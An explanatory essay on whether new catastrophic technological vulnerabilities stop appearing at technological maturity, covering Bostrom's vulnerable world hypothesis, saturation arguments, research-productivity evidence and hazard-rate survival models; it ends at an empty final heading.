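# Technological Maturity and Whether New Catastrophic Vulnerabilities Ever Stop Appearing

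## Technological maturity and the argument that danger ends there

Technological maturity is a hypothetical condition in which a civilization has almost no important capabilities left to develop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), defines it as having capabilities that allow a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly reach, given unlimited time. Inventions have produced danger as well as wealth, and a mature civilization would have few left to make, so some writers infer that danger from new technology would then end for good. Others answer that some means of destruction might keep an advantage over every defense, even at maturity.

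If dangerous discoveries run out and defenses catch up, people can finish the task of protecting civilization, apart from upkeep, and emergency measures along the way can be temporary. If not, every generation inherits the task, and a single failure can undo the success of all earlier generations. The essay *State space of x-risk trajectories* describes the finished task as an absorbing state, a term from probability theory for a condition that a system never leaves once it has entered it. Extinction is one absorbing state. The essay treats existential safety as another, meaning a future in which society has enough wisdom and coordination to guarantee that it avoids such catastrophes. The dispute is over whether technological maturity would provide that kind of safety.

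People have hoped for decades that technological danger is a passing phase, and others have doubted it for as long. In the 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann attributed the crisis of his time to machines and weapons whose reach had become too large for the Earth and its political units. He expected no permanent cure, only relative safety that depended on day-to-day judgment. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the hopeful view its usual name in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he imagined planetary civilizations that either limit themselves and survive a "time of perils" or perish. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord called the state after this period existential security, meaning that the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss is low and stays low. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic study, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024)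 accept that a long future depends on the present being a time of perils, but they also report the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that proponents have mostly asserted the idea without a strong defense. Dario Amodei uses a similar image in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived its "technological adolescence".

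### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. In the closest historical cases, the inventions came from elsewhere. He suggests that European ships and weapons were in effect a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

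To show what a homemade black ball might look like, Bostrom changes one fact of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work established that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, which he calls "easy nukes", anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have found it too, and no government could have rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. Hundreds of people would have been willing to destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Nobody in 1933 knew that real nuclear weapons would be much harder to make, and human caution was not what made them hard.

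The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact claim is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

Devastation means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world output fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom sets the threshold far below extinction because he wants to know when the present world order becomes dangerous enough to justify drastic changes to it, and a catastrophe that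 left most people alive could still justify them. Devastation can therefore happen more than once. In the "easy nukes" world, the survivors might rebuild, but they would remember or rediscover the bomb-making technique as soon as they could make sheet glass and electricity again.

The semi-anarchic default condition is, roughly, how the world is organized now. Bostrom gives it three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or a small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
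- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would act to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The hypothesis is about what happens by default, so it can be true of a civilization that survives. Bostrom considers stronger policing and global governance the most general remedies, though he acknowledges that both could do great harm. He calls whether the hypothesis is true "an open question", but adds that the available evidence gives nobody good reason to be confident that it is false.

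### Four types of vulnerability

A vulnerability here is a capability or flaw that lets someone cause catastrophic damage. Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who causes the damage and why.

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same group could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

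In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives, usually states, have incentives to do something enormously destructive. An example is "safe first strike". Strategists widely credit the stability of the later Cold War to each superpower's ability to retaliate after an attack, especially from submarines the other side could not find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that fired first might have come through relatively unharmed. Each side's fear that the other would strike first could then have pushed both toward war, even if neither wanted one.

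In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up, so no single actor needs to be capable of great destruction. In the "worse global warming" scenario, Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, so that ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.

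The remaining category, Type-0, covers accidents. A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people go ahead with it because they wrongly believe it will do more good than harm. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment starts a self-sustaining reaction that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analyzed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Bostrom thinks a mistake in such an analysis is the more likely danger, and cites the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as a precedent. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that lithium-7, one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb, would contribute nothing. It contributed more energy than the other isotope, and the yield was 15 megatons.

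### How vulnerabilities open and close

A vulnerability may be temporary. The one in "easy nukes" begins when somebody discovers an easy way to produce nuclear explosions. According to Bostrom, it ends when technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when civilization regresses so far that nobody can produce them any more. Regress would not reliably end the vulnerability, because finished bombs could outlast the ability to build new ones.

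Closing a vulnerability differs from what Bostrom calls stabilizing the world against it. In a stabilized world, policing, governance or people's motives have changed enough that an open vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe. The destructive technique still works and no defense against it exists, so the full danger returns if the institutions that prevent its use fail.

Some vulnerabilities may never close. If no protective technology is possible and no regress occurs, the world becomes "permanently vulnerable", and Bostrom suggests that protection against real nuclear weapons may be impossible. He returns to this possibility when discussing differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. That policy works well when a defense is coming and the danger lies in the wait for it. If a new weapon adds some risk every month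 until the defense is ready, developing the defense a month sooner removes a month of risk. The policy does not by itself solve cases in which protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or in which destruction has the advantage "even at technological maturity". Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this last possibility is, but if it is real, the work of closing vulnerabilities can't be finished.

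### The saturation argument

The case for that hope can also start from the urn. If the urn holds a limited number of balls, people will one day have drawn nearly all of them, and the surprises will stop. Written out in full, this saturation argument has five steps:

1. Technological capabilities have a ceiling.
2. Civilization survives long enough to come close to the ceiling.
3. By then, people have discovered every route to mass destruction.
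4. Every such route has an affordable defense.
5. People put the defenses in place everywhere and keep them working.

It follows that no vulnerability is open, because a vulnerability is closed once an affordable defense exists and is in place. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject at least one step, and each step can fail in a different way.

Whether there is a ceiling on technological capability depends partly on physics and partly on whether research runs out of things to find. Without a ceiling, there would always be more technologies to discover, and the idea of technological maturity would lose its meaning.

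The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns whether civilization survives some point on the way to technological maturity, so it is compatible with the saturation argument, which concerns the danger that remains at maturity. A person can expect the coming centuries to be extremely dangerous and still expect safety for whoever survives them. Sagan's idea of a time of perils combines these two expectations. Civilization could also fail to reach maturity by giving up invention, but it would then be left with whatever vulnerabilities existed when it stopped. Bostrom considers a general halt unrealistic and thinks it would sacrifice so much that it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

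A highly productive civilization would not necessarily know every danger. It might be able to make almost anything it wanted and still have overlooked some cheap and peculiar combination of materials that nobody had a reason to try. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew enough physics to build it but were wrong about where most of its energy would come from. Bostrom also uses "technology" very broadly, to include ideologies, organizational techniques and institutional designs, and it is hard to say what would count as having discovered all of those. However, a defender does not always need to know the exact threat. Good air filtration would give some protection against airborne pathogens that nobody has yet designed. The argument could therefore hold even if some particular dangers remained unknown, provided that general defenses covered them.

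The requirement that a defense be affordable is harder to relax. A shield that could stop every bomb would not remove the vulnerability if it cost more than the cities it protected. Technological maturity makes attackers more capable as well as defenders, so which of them comes out ahead depends on what physical law and economics allow in each case.

Even a cheap defense protects only the places that have it. If a pathogen could kill billions after one release, a gap in a single country might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Defenses also wear out, and people who have gone a thousand years without an attack may stop paying for them. Keeping defenses in place everywhere takes continuing maintenance and political work, which no discovery completes.

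If technology has a ceiling, and a civilization survives to reach it and knows all the dangers, no new vulnerabilities will appear, but existing ones may remain open. Readers most often misread the argument by missing this distinction. When the urn is empty, every ball has been drawn, including the black ones. In a mature "easy nukes" world, physicists would have nothing left to discover, but anyone with a battery and some glass could still destroy a city.

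Conversely, a civilization might go on discovering new dangers forever and close each of them before anyone had used it. Signs that research is slowing down are therefore evidence about whether new vulnerabilities will appear, but only weak evidence about whether old ones will close. That depends on how hard attack is compared with defense and on how thoroughly people install the defenses they have.

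### Step risks and state risks

The distinction between step risks and state risks expresses the same point in terms of time. *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another. A civilization faces it once, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. A state risk comes from being in a condition and accumulates for as long as that condition lasts. The entry gives the example of asteroids. Unless people learn to deflect them, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029.

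Risk from transitions and constant risk behave very differently over long periods. If a civilization must make ten dangerous transitions, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster, it has about a 90 percent chance of surviving them all, whether they take a century or a million years, and then the danger ends. If it instead faces a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, its chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37 percent, and its chance of surviving ten thousand is about 1 in 22,000. The yearly chance is called a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in a period given survival up to that period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same distinction in their models, where risk can depend on the level of technology or on how fast it changes. They show that if risk depends on the level, catastrophe is eventually certain unless the hazard rate falls toward zero.

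The EA Forum entry associates natural dangers with state risk and human-made ones with step risk. Since human-made dangers make up most of the total by Ord's estimates, the entry concludes that most of the danger comes from transitions. That would support the hope that maturity brings safety, because transitions end. But the association is loose. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought both kinds of risk, and only the step risk has passed. The step risk was that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a possibility the physicist Edward Teller raised in 1942. Calculations indicated that this would not happen, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. The state risk, nuclear war, began at about the same time and has continued ever since. The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, and nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote.

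The four types of vulnerability divide in the same way. Type-0 accidents are mostly step risks, since they happen when people first try something, and they would become rare in a civilization with little left to try. The other types are easy means of mass destruction, a standing advantage for whoever strikes first, and profitable activities that slowly ruin the planet. These begin with a discovery but remain dangerous for as long as the capability exists and no defense or institution contains it. Technological maturity would end the step risks of invention, but it would end a state risk only if it also supplied a working defense. A mature civilization would have an extremely long time in which that defense could be missing.

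## Whether discovery ever ends: physical limits and the record of research

The saturation argument requires that technological capabilities have a ceiling and that a civilization near that ceiling will have found every route to mass destruction. Physics supports the first claim well, but the second is much harder to defend, because a civilization could reach the limits of energy and computing power after examining only a tiny fraction of the things it could build.

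### The technological completion conjecture

The claim that discovery will eventually be complete usually starts from the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) states in *The Future of Humanity*. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, even if nobody yet knows how to build it.

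The conjecture assumes that the order of research doesn't affect which capabilities people eventually develop. Governments can change that order by funding one field and neglecting another. Bostrom expects people to reach the neglected capabilities anyway, either indirectly or because better instruments and theories eventually make the direct route take very little effort.

He names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might never develop the only technology that provides it, even though they could and research continued elsewhere. Feasible technologies certainly can go undeveloped for a long time. In *Differential Technology Development*, the researcher Anders Sandberg recounts that Charles Babbage envisioned a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but engineers did not build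 most of it until 1991. Sandberg adds that workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts precisely enough.

Sandberg also points out that people cannot do everything that is doable. The expansion of the universe limits the resources that intelligent life can reach, and the likely decay of protons limits its time. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg considers this an uninteresting objection to the conjecture. He cares whether an advanced civilization could obtain any significant capability that it needed or wanted, and he notes that only one person or a small group might want it.

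This reply saves the conjecture but gives little support to the saturation argument, because a civilization could be able to build anything on request without knowing which requests would be catastrophic.

### Limits on speed, energy and growth

The completion conjecture doesn't imply a ceiling, since the list of possible capabilities could be endless. The case for a ceiling comes from physics.

Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilization spreading out from Earth can occupy at most a sphere whose radius grows by one light-year per year. The sphere's volume grows with the cube of time, but an economy that keeps doubling at regular intervals eventually outgrows it.

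Physics also limits computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A civilization that captured the Sun's entire output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, could erase roughly 10⁴⁷ bits a second at that temperature. This limit is less strict than the speed of light, because colder computers need less energy to erase each bit, and reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle do much of their work below Landauer's minimum.

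In *This Can't Go On*, the writer Holden Karnofsky applies physical limits to economic growth. An economy growing 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its original size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. People could not even reach most of the galaxy in that time, because they could travel at most 8,200 light-years without going faster than light. Energy use would reach its limit sooner. Karnofsky cites an estimate that if energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, it would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

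Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* addresses some readers' objection that creativity might keep raising the quality of life without using more material. He had already granted that people might conceivably find a way to support several world economies on each atom, but he would not bet on it. It is hard to avoid his conclusion that growth of a few percent a year must end within several thousand years, which is a short time compared with how long the human species has existed.

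However, these limits restrict how much energy a civilization can use, how much matter it can arrange and how fast it can compute, but not how many different things it can make one after another. A publisher with a fixed stock of paper can keep publishing new books by recycling old ones. A new danger may need very little energy or matter, so an economy that has stopped growing could still produce one.

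### What slowing research shows

Physical limits are still far away. The record of research might nevertheless show that people are already running out of things to find, and the best-known measurements of this come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divide economic growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

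"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the whole United States economy's growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth that added labor and capital do not explain. It measures research effort by dividing national investment in research and other intellectual products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired.

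Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States has risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of this fall reflects the extra effort, since economic growth slowed by less than half. At this rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same speed.

Bloom and colleagues also looked at narrower fields to check whether the national figures hid steady productivity within each one. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and it fell in more than 85 percent of the firms in their sample. But some cancer research became much more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before the trend reversed, which suggests that ideas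 in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

Discovery can slow without ending. Bloom and colleagues define ideas as proportional improvements, so a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. By this definition, going from a thousand transistors on a chip to two thousand is as much progress as going from one billion to two billion, although the later step adds a million times as many transistors. Researchers can therefore become less productive by this measure while making the same absolute progress each year, or more. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

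Bloom and colleagues consider their evidence broadly consistent with a kind of model in which technology has no ceiling. In that model, research productivity is proportional to *A* raised to the power −β, where *A* is the level of technology and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number of researchers stays constant, *A* eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/β. Their estimate of β for the American economy is 3.4, so technology doubles each time the elapsed time grows by a factor of about 10.6. Progress in the model becomes extremely slow but never stops. Over the 85 years of data, this curve could look much like one about to level off at a maximum, so the measurements cannot establish which curve is correct.

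In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues dispute even the slowdown in ideas. They object that earlier researchers inferred the number of ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, market structure and other factors. They linked census records of American firms to patents from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research had risen. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patent grants rose by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and 4.8 percent near the end. Patents per dollar fell among publicly traded firms, which Bloom and colleagues had used for their firm-level estimates, but not among firms overall.

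Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect measure, since many ideas are never patented. They found that the link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, which partly answers the worry that patents have become less valuable. Their results make it risky to treat slow economic growth as a sign that inventors are running out of ideas.

Both studies measure commercially useful progress, which is only loosely related to danger. A recipe for a new pathogen might add nothing to national output, and its inventor would probably not patent it. Even if productivity growth stopped, somebody might still find such a recipe.

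### Arguments that discovery has no end

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that the growth of knowledge has no natural limit. In his account, people make progress by proposing explanations and correcting their errors, and solving one problem always exposes others. He also argues that people with the right knowledge can bring about any physical change that the laws of nature allow. This claim is close to the completion conjecture, but Deutsch does not expect a time when people have found nearly everything important. He thinks unforeseen dangers will keep arriving, and that people's best protection is their ability to create new knowledge quickly. A civilization might survive indefinitely this way, but it would have to keep solving problems.

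The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended a similar view of science in *Scientific Progress* (1978) and *The Limits of Science* (1984). He adopted Kant's principle that every answer to a scientific question raises new questions. He also argued that scientists find new phenomena by extending their instruments to new extremes of temperature, pressure and energy, and that each extension costs more than the one before. Rescher therefore expected discovery to keep slowing without ever being complete. The figures of Bloom and colleagues fit this view at least as well as they fit the view that discovery is approaching a limit.

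Rescher's picture is somewhat reassuring for someone worried about cheap weapons, because a phenomenon that appears only in an enormous particle accelerator is unlikely to help a small group with ordinary equipment. But people also make discoveries by combining cheap things they already have, without reaching new physical extremes.

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) built a model of economic growth on such combinations. New ideas come from pairing old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to produce better ones. From 100 components, people can make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations of any size. Each success also becomes a new component, which adds further possible combinations. In an example from the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, growth looks roughly exponential for five periods and then becomes much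 faster, with the new ideas in each later period vastly outnumbering all the earlier ones.

Weitzman concluded that potential ideas are so abundant that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn them into usable ones. Ten billion people, each testing one combination per second, would need about 4 trillion years, roughly 300 times the age of the universe, to test every possible combination of 100 components.

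The space of possible viral genomes is even larger. The number of possible sequences 30,000 letters long, about the length of a coronavirus genome, has about 18,000 digits, while Karnofsky's upper figure for the number of atoms in the galaxy has only 71. The number of sequences is finite, but no civilization could try them all.

These counts exaggerate the number of surprises, because nearly all random genomes would do nothing. A good theory can also rule out an enormous number of designs at once, so scientists don't have to test each one. Conservation of energy, for example, excludes every proposed perpetual motion machine. The saturation argument therefore requires either theories good enough for people to identify every serious danger or defenses that work without that knowledge.

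### Basic capabilities and the systems built from them

Much of this dispute comes from confusing basic capabilities with the systems built from them. Basic capabilities include producing energy from fusion, placing atoms precisely, and computing close to Landauer's minimum. There may well be a limited number of these, and Bostrom restricted his conjecture to them. A system is a particular arrangement of capabilities, such as a power grid, a genome or a computer program, and people can keep building new ones without limit. For example, a computer processor has a fixed and fairly short list of basic instructions, all known to its designers, but programmers still write new programs with new mistakes in them every day.

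A mature civilization could therefore have a complete list of basic capabilities and still be surprised by its own systems. How serious this is depends on where the dangers come from. Bostrom's "easy nukes" follow from a simple property of matter, so people with a complete physics could probably find them by calculation before anyone built one. But a flaw in the software that controls every water supply on a continent would not exist until somebody wrote the software, so no earlier survey of physics or engineering could have listed it.

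Endless variety would matter less if the dangers fell into a few kinds, because a general defense, such as air filtration against unknown pathogens, could then cover each kind. The third step of the saturation argument is most plausible if it requires people to know only every kind of danger, not every individual danger. The argument then depends heavily on the fourth step, because people must have an affordable defense against all dangers of each kind. Flaws in newly built systems are the hardest case, because they can be as varied as the systems themselves.

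David Manheim takes the worry about systems furthest in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. He argues that a civilization could collapse just by accumulating white and gray balls from Bostrom's urn, without ever drawing a black one. Each new system depends on many older ones. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the resulting fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

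Manheim begins with a simple calculation. Suppose a system needs every one of its *N* components, and each fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ. The chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ)

A system that needs all 100 of its components, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing, has a 63 percent chance of failing. Real systems have backups, but those can share a hidden weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut down.

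Manheim argues that competition makes the problem worse. The worst that can happen to a company is that it goes out of business, so it has too little reason to pay for protection against failures that would also ruin everyone else. Moderate precautions can even be harmful, because if they make failures rarer without eliminating them, people have time to build larger and more closely connected systems before the next failure. By then they may have scrapped the older equipment and lost the skills they would need to go back.

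Manheim accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of its main assumptions is false. New technology must keep favoring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming or communications. Resources must not become so abundant that backups are easy to provide, and weaknesses must remain hard to find in advance. Technological maturity would make the last two assumptions less likely to hold, since a very rich civilization could build spare capacity and would have better tools for finding weaknesses. Computer networks show that engineers can build resilience deliberately, though Manheim notes that they usually build it against the failures they expect. His argument is more convincing for a civilization still growing quickly than for a mature one. But the danger he identifies needs no attacker, so better policing would not remove it.

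### Mapping technologies in advance

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping which technologies are possible before anyone builds them, so that people don't have to wait for dangers to appear. He objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look like a lottery, arguing that each technology grows out of others in ways people can study. He wants researchers to build a real version of the "tech tree" found in many strategy games, which shows which inventions a player needs before reaching the next. They would mark its dangerous branches and use it to decide where to stop or take precautions.

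The main method would be exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what human scientists could plausibly reach, including things nobody can build yet. Bostrom calls this approach "theoretical applied science", a term from the engineer Eric Drexler. Its practitioners simulate possible systems on computers or derive their properties from established laws. Bostrom thinks it is arguably the best method available for such questions, but warns that it won't always give a clear answer.

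Ćirković compares the map to a mechanic's understanding of a car. A good mechanic knows what each group of parts does and which parts tend to fail, without remembering the exact specifications of tens of thousands of parts. A map of technology could be useful at a similar level of detail. He argues that technologies are easier to map than abstract science or art, because engineers develop them by testing and improving them in steps they can explain, usually in terms of neighboring technologies. Forecasters already use patent analysis, expert surveys and computer simulation to study single industries, and he suggests combining such methods.

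Critics may reply that the space is too complex to map. If nobody has predicted a technology, its connection to present knowledge is probably weak and indirect, so the most surprising dangers are also the hardest to map. Some threats might also work through society, for instance by distorting public discussion, and those are even harder to model. Ćirković answers that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and Orville Wright said no flying machine would ever travel from New York to Paris. Ćirković concedes that these examples don't prove the space can be mapped, but he places the burden of proof on those who say it can't.

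The examples also count against him. Wright had flown the first successful airplane and still couldn't foresee the next few decades of his own field. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a similar case. Admiral William Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well, yet he said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Without nuclear physics, the idea that bringing together two inert pieces of metal could destroy a city would have seemed absurd. Forecasts based on incomplete theories leave out possibilities that the forecasters cannot see.

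Even mathematics, which doesn't depend on expensive instruments, has produced such surprises. Multiplication is one of the oldest operations in arithmetic, and the ordinary school method of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. Around 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, conjectured that no method could do substantially better. A student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one within about a week. Others kept improving on Karatsuba's method, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven described one that takes about *n* log *n* steps.

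A conjecture Leonhard Euler made in 1769 is a closer parallel to an overlooked danger. It implied that two, three or four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find a counterexample: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check it with pencil and paper, yet nobody had found it in almost two centuries. A cheap weapon could likewise be hard to discover but easy to confirm.

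Mathematics also provides an example of a search that ended. Any method that sorts a list of *n* items by comparing them two at a time needs, in the worst case, at least about *n* log *n* comparisons, because each comparison can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible. Known methods already come close to this minimum, so nobody will find a substantially faster one of that type. Such a proof can settle a question permanently, which failed attempts cannot do, but it covers only the methods it describes. Programs that sort whole numbers by their digits, for example, can be faster. The equivalent for dangerous technologies would be a proof that no cheap route to some form of destruction exists. Before they could begin such a proof, researchers would need a precise description of everything an attacker might try.

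These results also make the evidence from research productivity harder to interpret. A student found a substantially faster way to multiply numbers after people had gone thousands of years without one, which could have suggested that none existed. A mature civilization would presumably have much better researchers than any today, so it would overlook less. But it could not conclude from a century without discoveries that it had overlooked nothing.

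Mapping would probably work best for basic capabilities, where physics limits the possibilities, and worst for the systems that people build from them. A public map of dangerous technologies would also be risky, because it would help anyone who wanted to build them. Nielsen mentions that people who worry about a catastrophe are often reluctant to describe it in detail, in case the description helps to bring it about.

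### How quickly maturity could arrive

At present rates of growth, a civilization might take thousands of years to approach its physical limits, but growth could speed up. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20. He considers such growth possible if people develop copyable technology that can do the work of human minds, such as sufficiently advanced AI.

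*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. The number of human researchers grows slowly, while the total amount of thinking AI systems can do has been growing far faster. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, total research effort could increase enormously.

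If research effort has to double every 13 years to sustain steady growth, as Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest, a century of progress at the usual pace ends with about 200 times the initial effort. Making the same progress ten times as fast would take ten times as much effort at every stage, ending at about 2,000 times the initial effort. That is far more than population growth could provide, but perhaps not more than AI could, if thinking is the only bottleneck. Nielsen cautions that science also depends on observations, some of which take a long time. He expects very capable AI to remove many of the present bottlenecks and run into new ones.

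Reaching maturity faster would shorten the dangerous period before it, but would also leave less time to respond to each discovery. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, about six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. At ten times the speed, the gap would have been about eight months. AI might design defenses just as quickly, but people would still have to negotiate treaties, build factories and persuade every country to install the defenses. A civilization that reached the limit of its basic capabilities this quickly would also be relying on systems only a few years old, and most of their flaws would still be undiscovered.

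## Mathematical models of survival over the very long run

A civilization can have a good chance of lasting forever even if the risk it faces never reaches zero, as long as that risk falls fast enough. Probability theory gives an exact condition for how fast it must fall, but whether that condition will be met depends on technology and politics. Economists and philosophers have built models to work out what would help.

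### How fast the danger must fall

Let *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on be the hazard rates in successive periods, which can be years or centuries. The chance of surviving the first *n* periods is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

If every hazard is below one, the chance of surviving forever is above zero when the hazards have a finite sum, and it is zero when their sum grows without limit.

The chance of surviving a period with hazard *h* is 1 − *h*, which is never larger than *e*⁻ʰ, so the chance of surviving *n* periods is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of their hazards. If that sum grows without limit as *n* increases, the chance of survival shrinks to zero. If the sum stays finite, the hazards after some date must add up to less than one half. The chance of any catastrophe after that date can't exceed this total, so a civilization that reaches the date has a better than even chance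 of lasting forever. It also has some chance of reaching the date, because it only has to survive a finite number of periods, none of which is certain to destroy it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a continuous version of this result. They show that the chance of surviving forever is *e* to the power −*X*, where *X* is the cumulative risk, or the hazard added up over all future time. The chance is 90 percent if *X* is 0.1, 37 percent if *X* is 1, and zero if *X* is infinite.

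Three patterns of hazard per century show how much depends on the speed of the fall:

| Centuries | Survival if the hazard stays at 0.1% | Survival if a 10% hazard halves each century | Survival if the hazard is 10% divided by the century's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 81% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 81% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 81% | 24% |

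The constant hazard starts a hundred times smaller than the other two, but it leaves almost no chance of surviving to the ten-thousandth century. A hazard that starts at 10 percent and halves each century adds up to only 20 percent over all time. Nearly all of that risk falls in the first few centuries, so a civilization that survives them is almost completely safe.

The hazard in the last column also falls toward zero, in inverse proportion to elapsed time, and by the ten-thousandth century it is only a hundredth of the constant one. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the chance of survival keeps falling, roughly halving each time the elapsed time grows a thousandfold. Each century would be safer than any before it, yet catastrophe would still be certain eventually. Software engineers have measured failure rates that fall roughly in inverse proportion to testing time.

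Civilization doesn't need to last forever, since natural events will eventually end it if people don't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural events have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. They assume that the present risk from human activity is about 0.1 percent a year. That risk would have to fall by a factor of nearly 900 to match even this upper estimate of the natural risk.

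### Goetz's compounding risks

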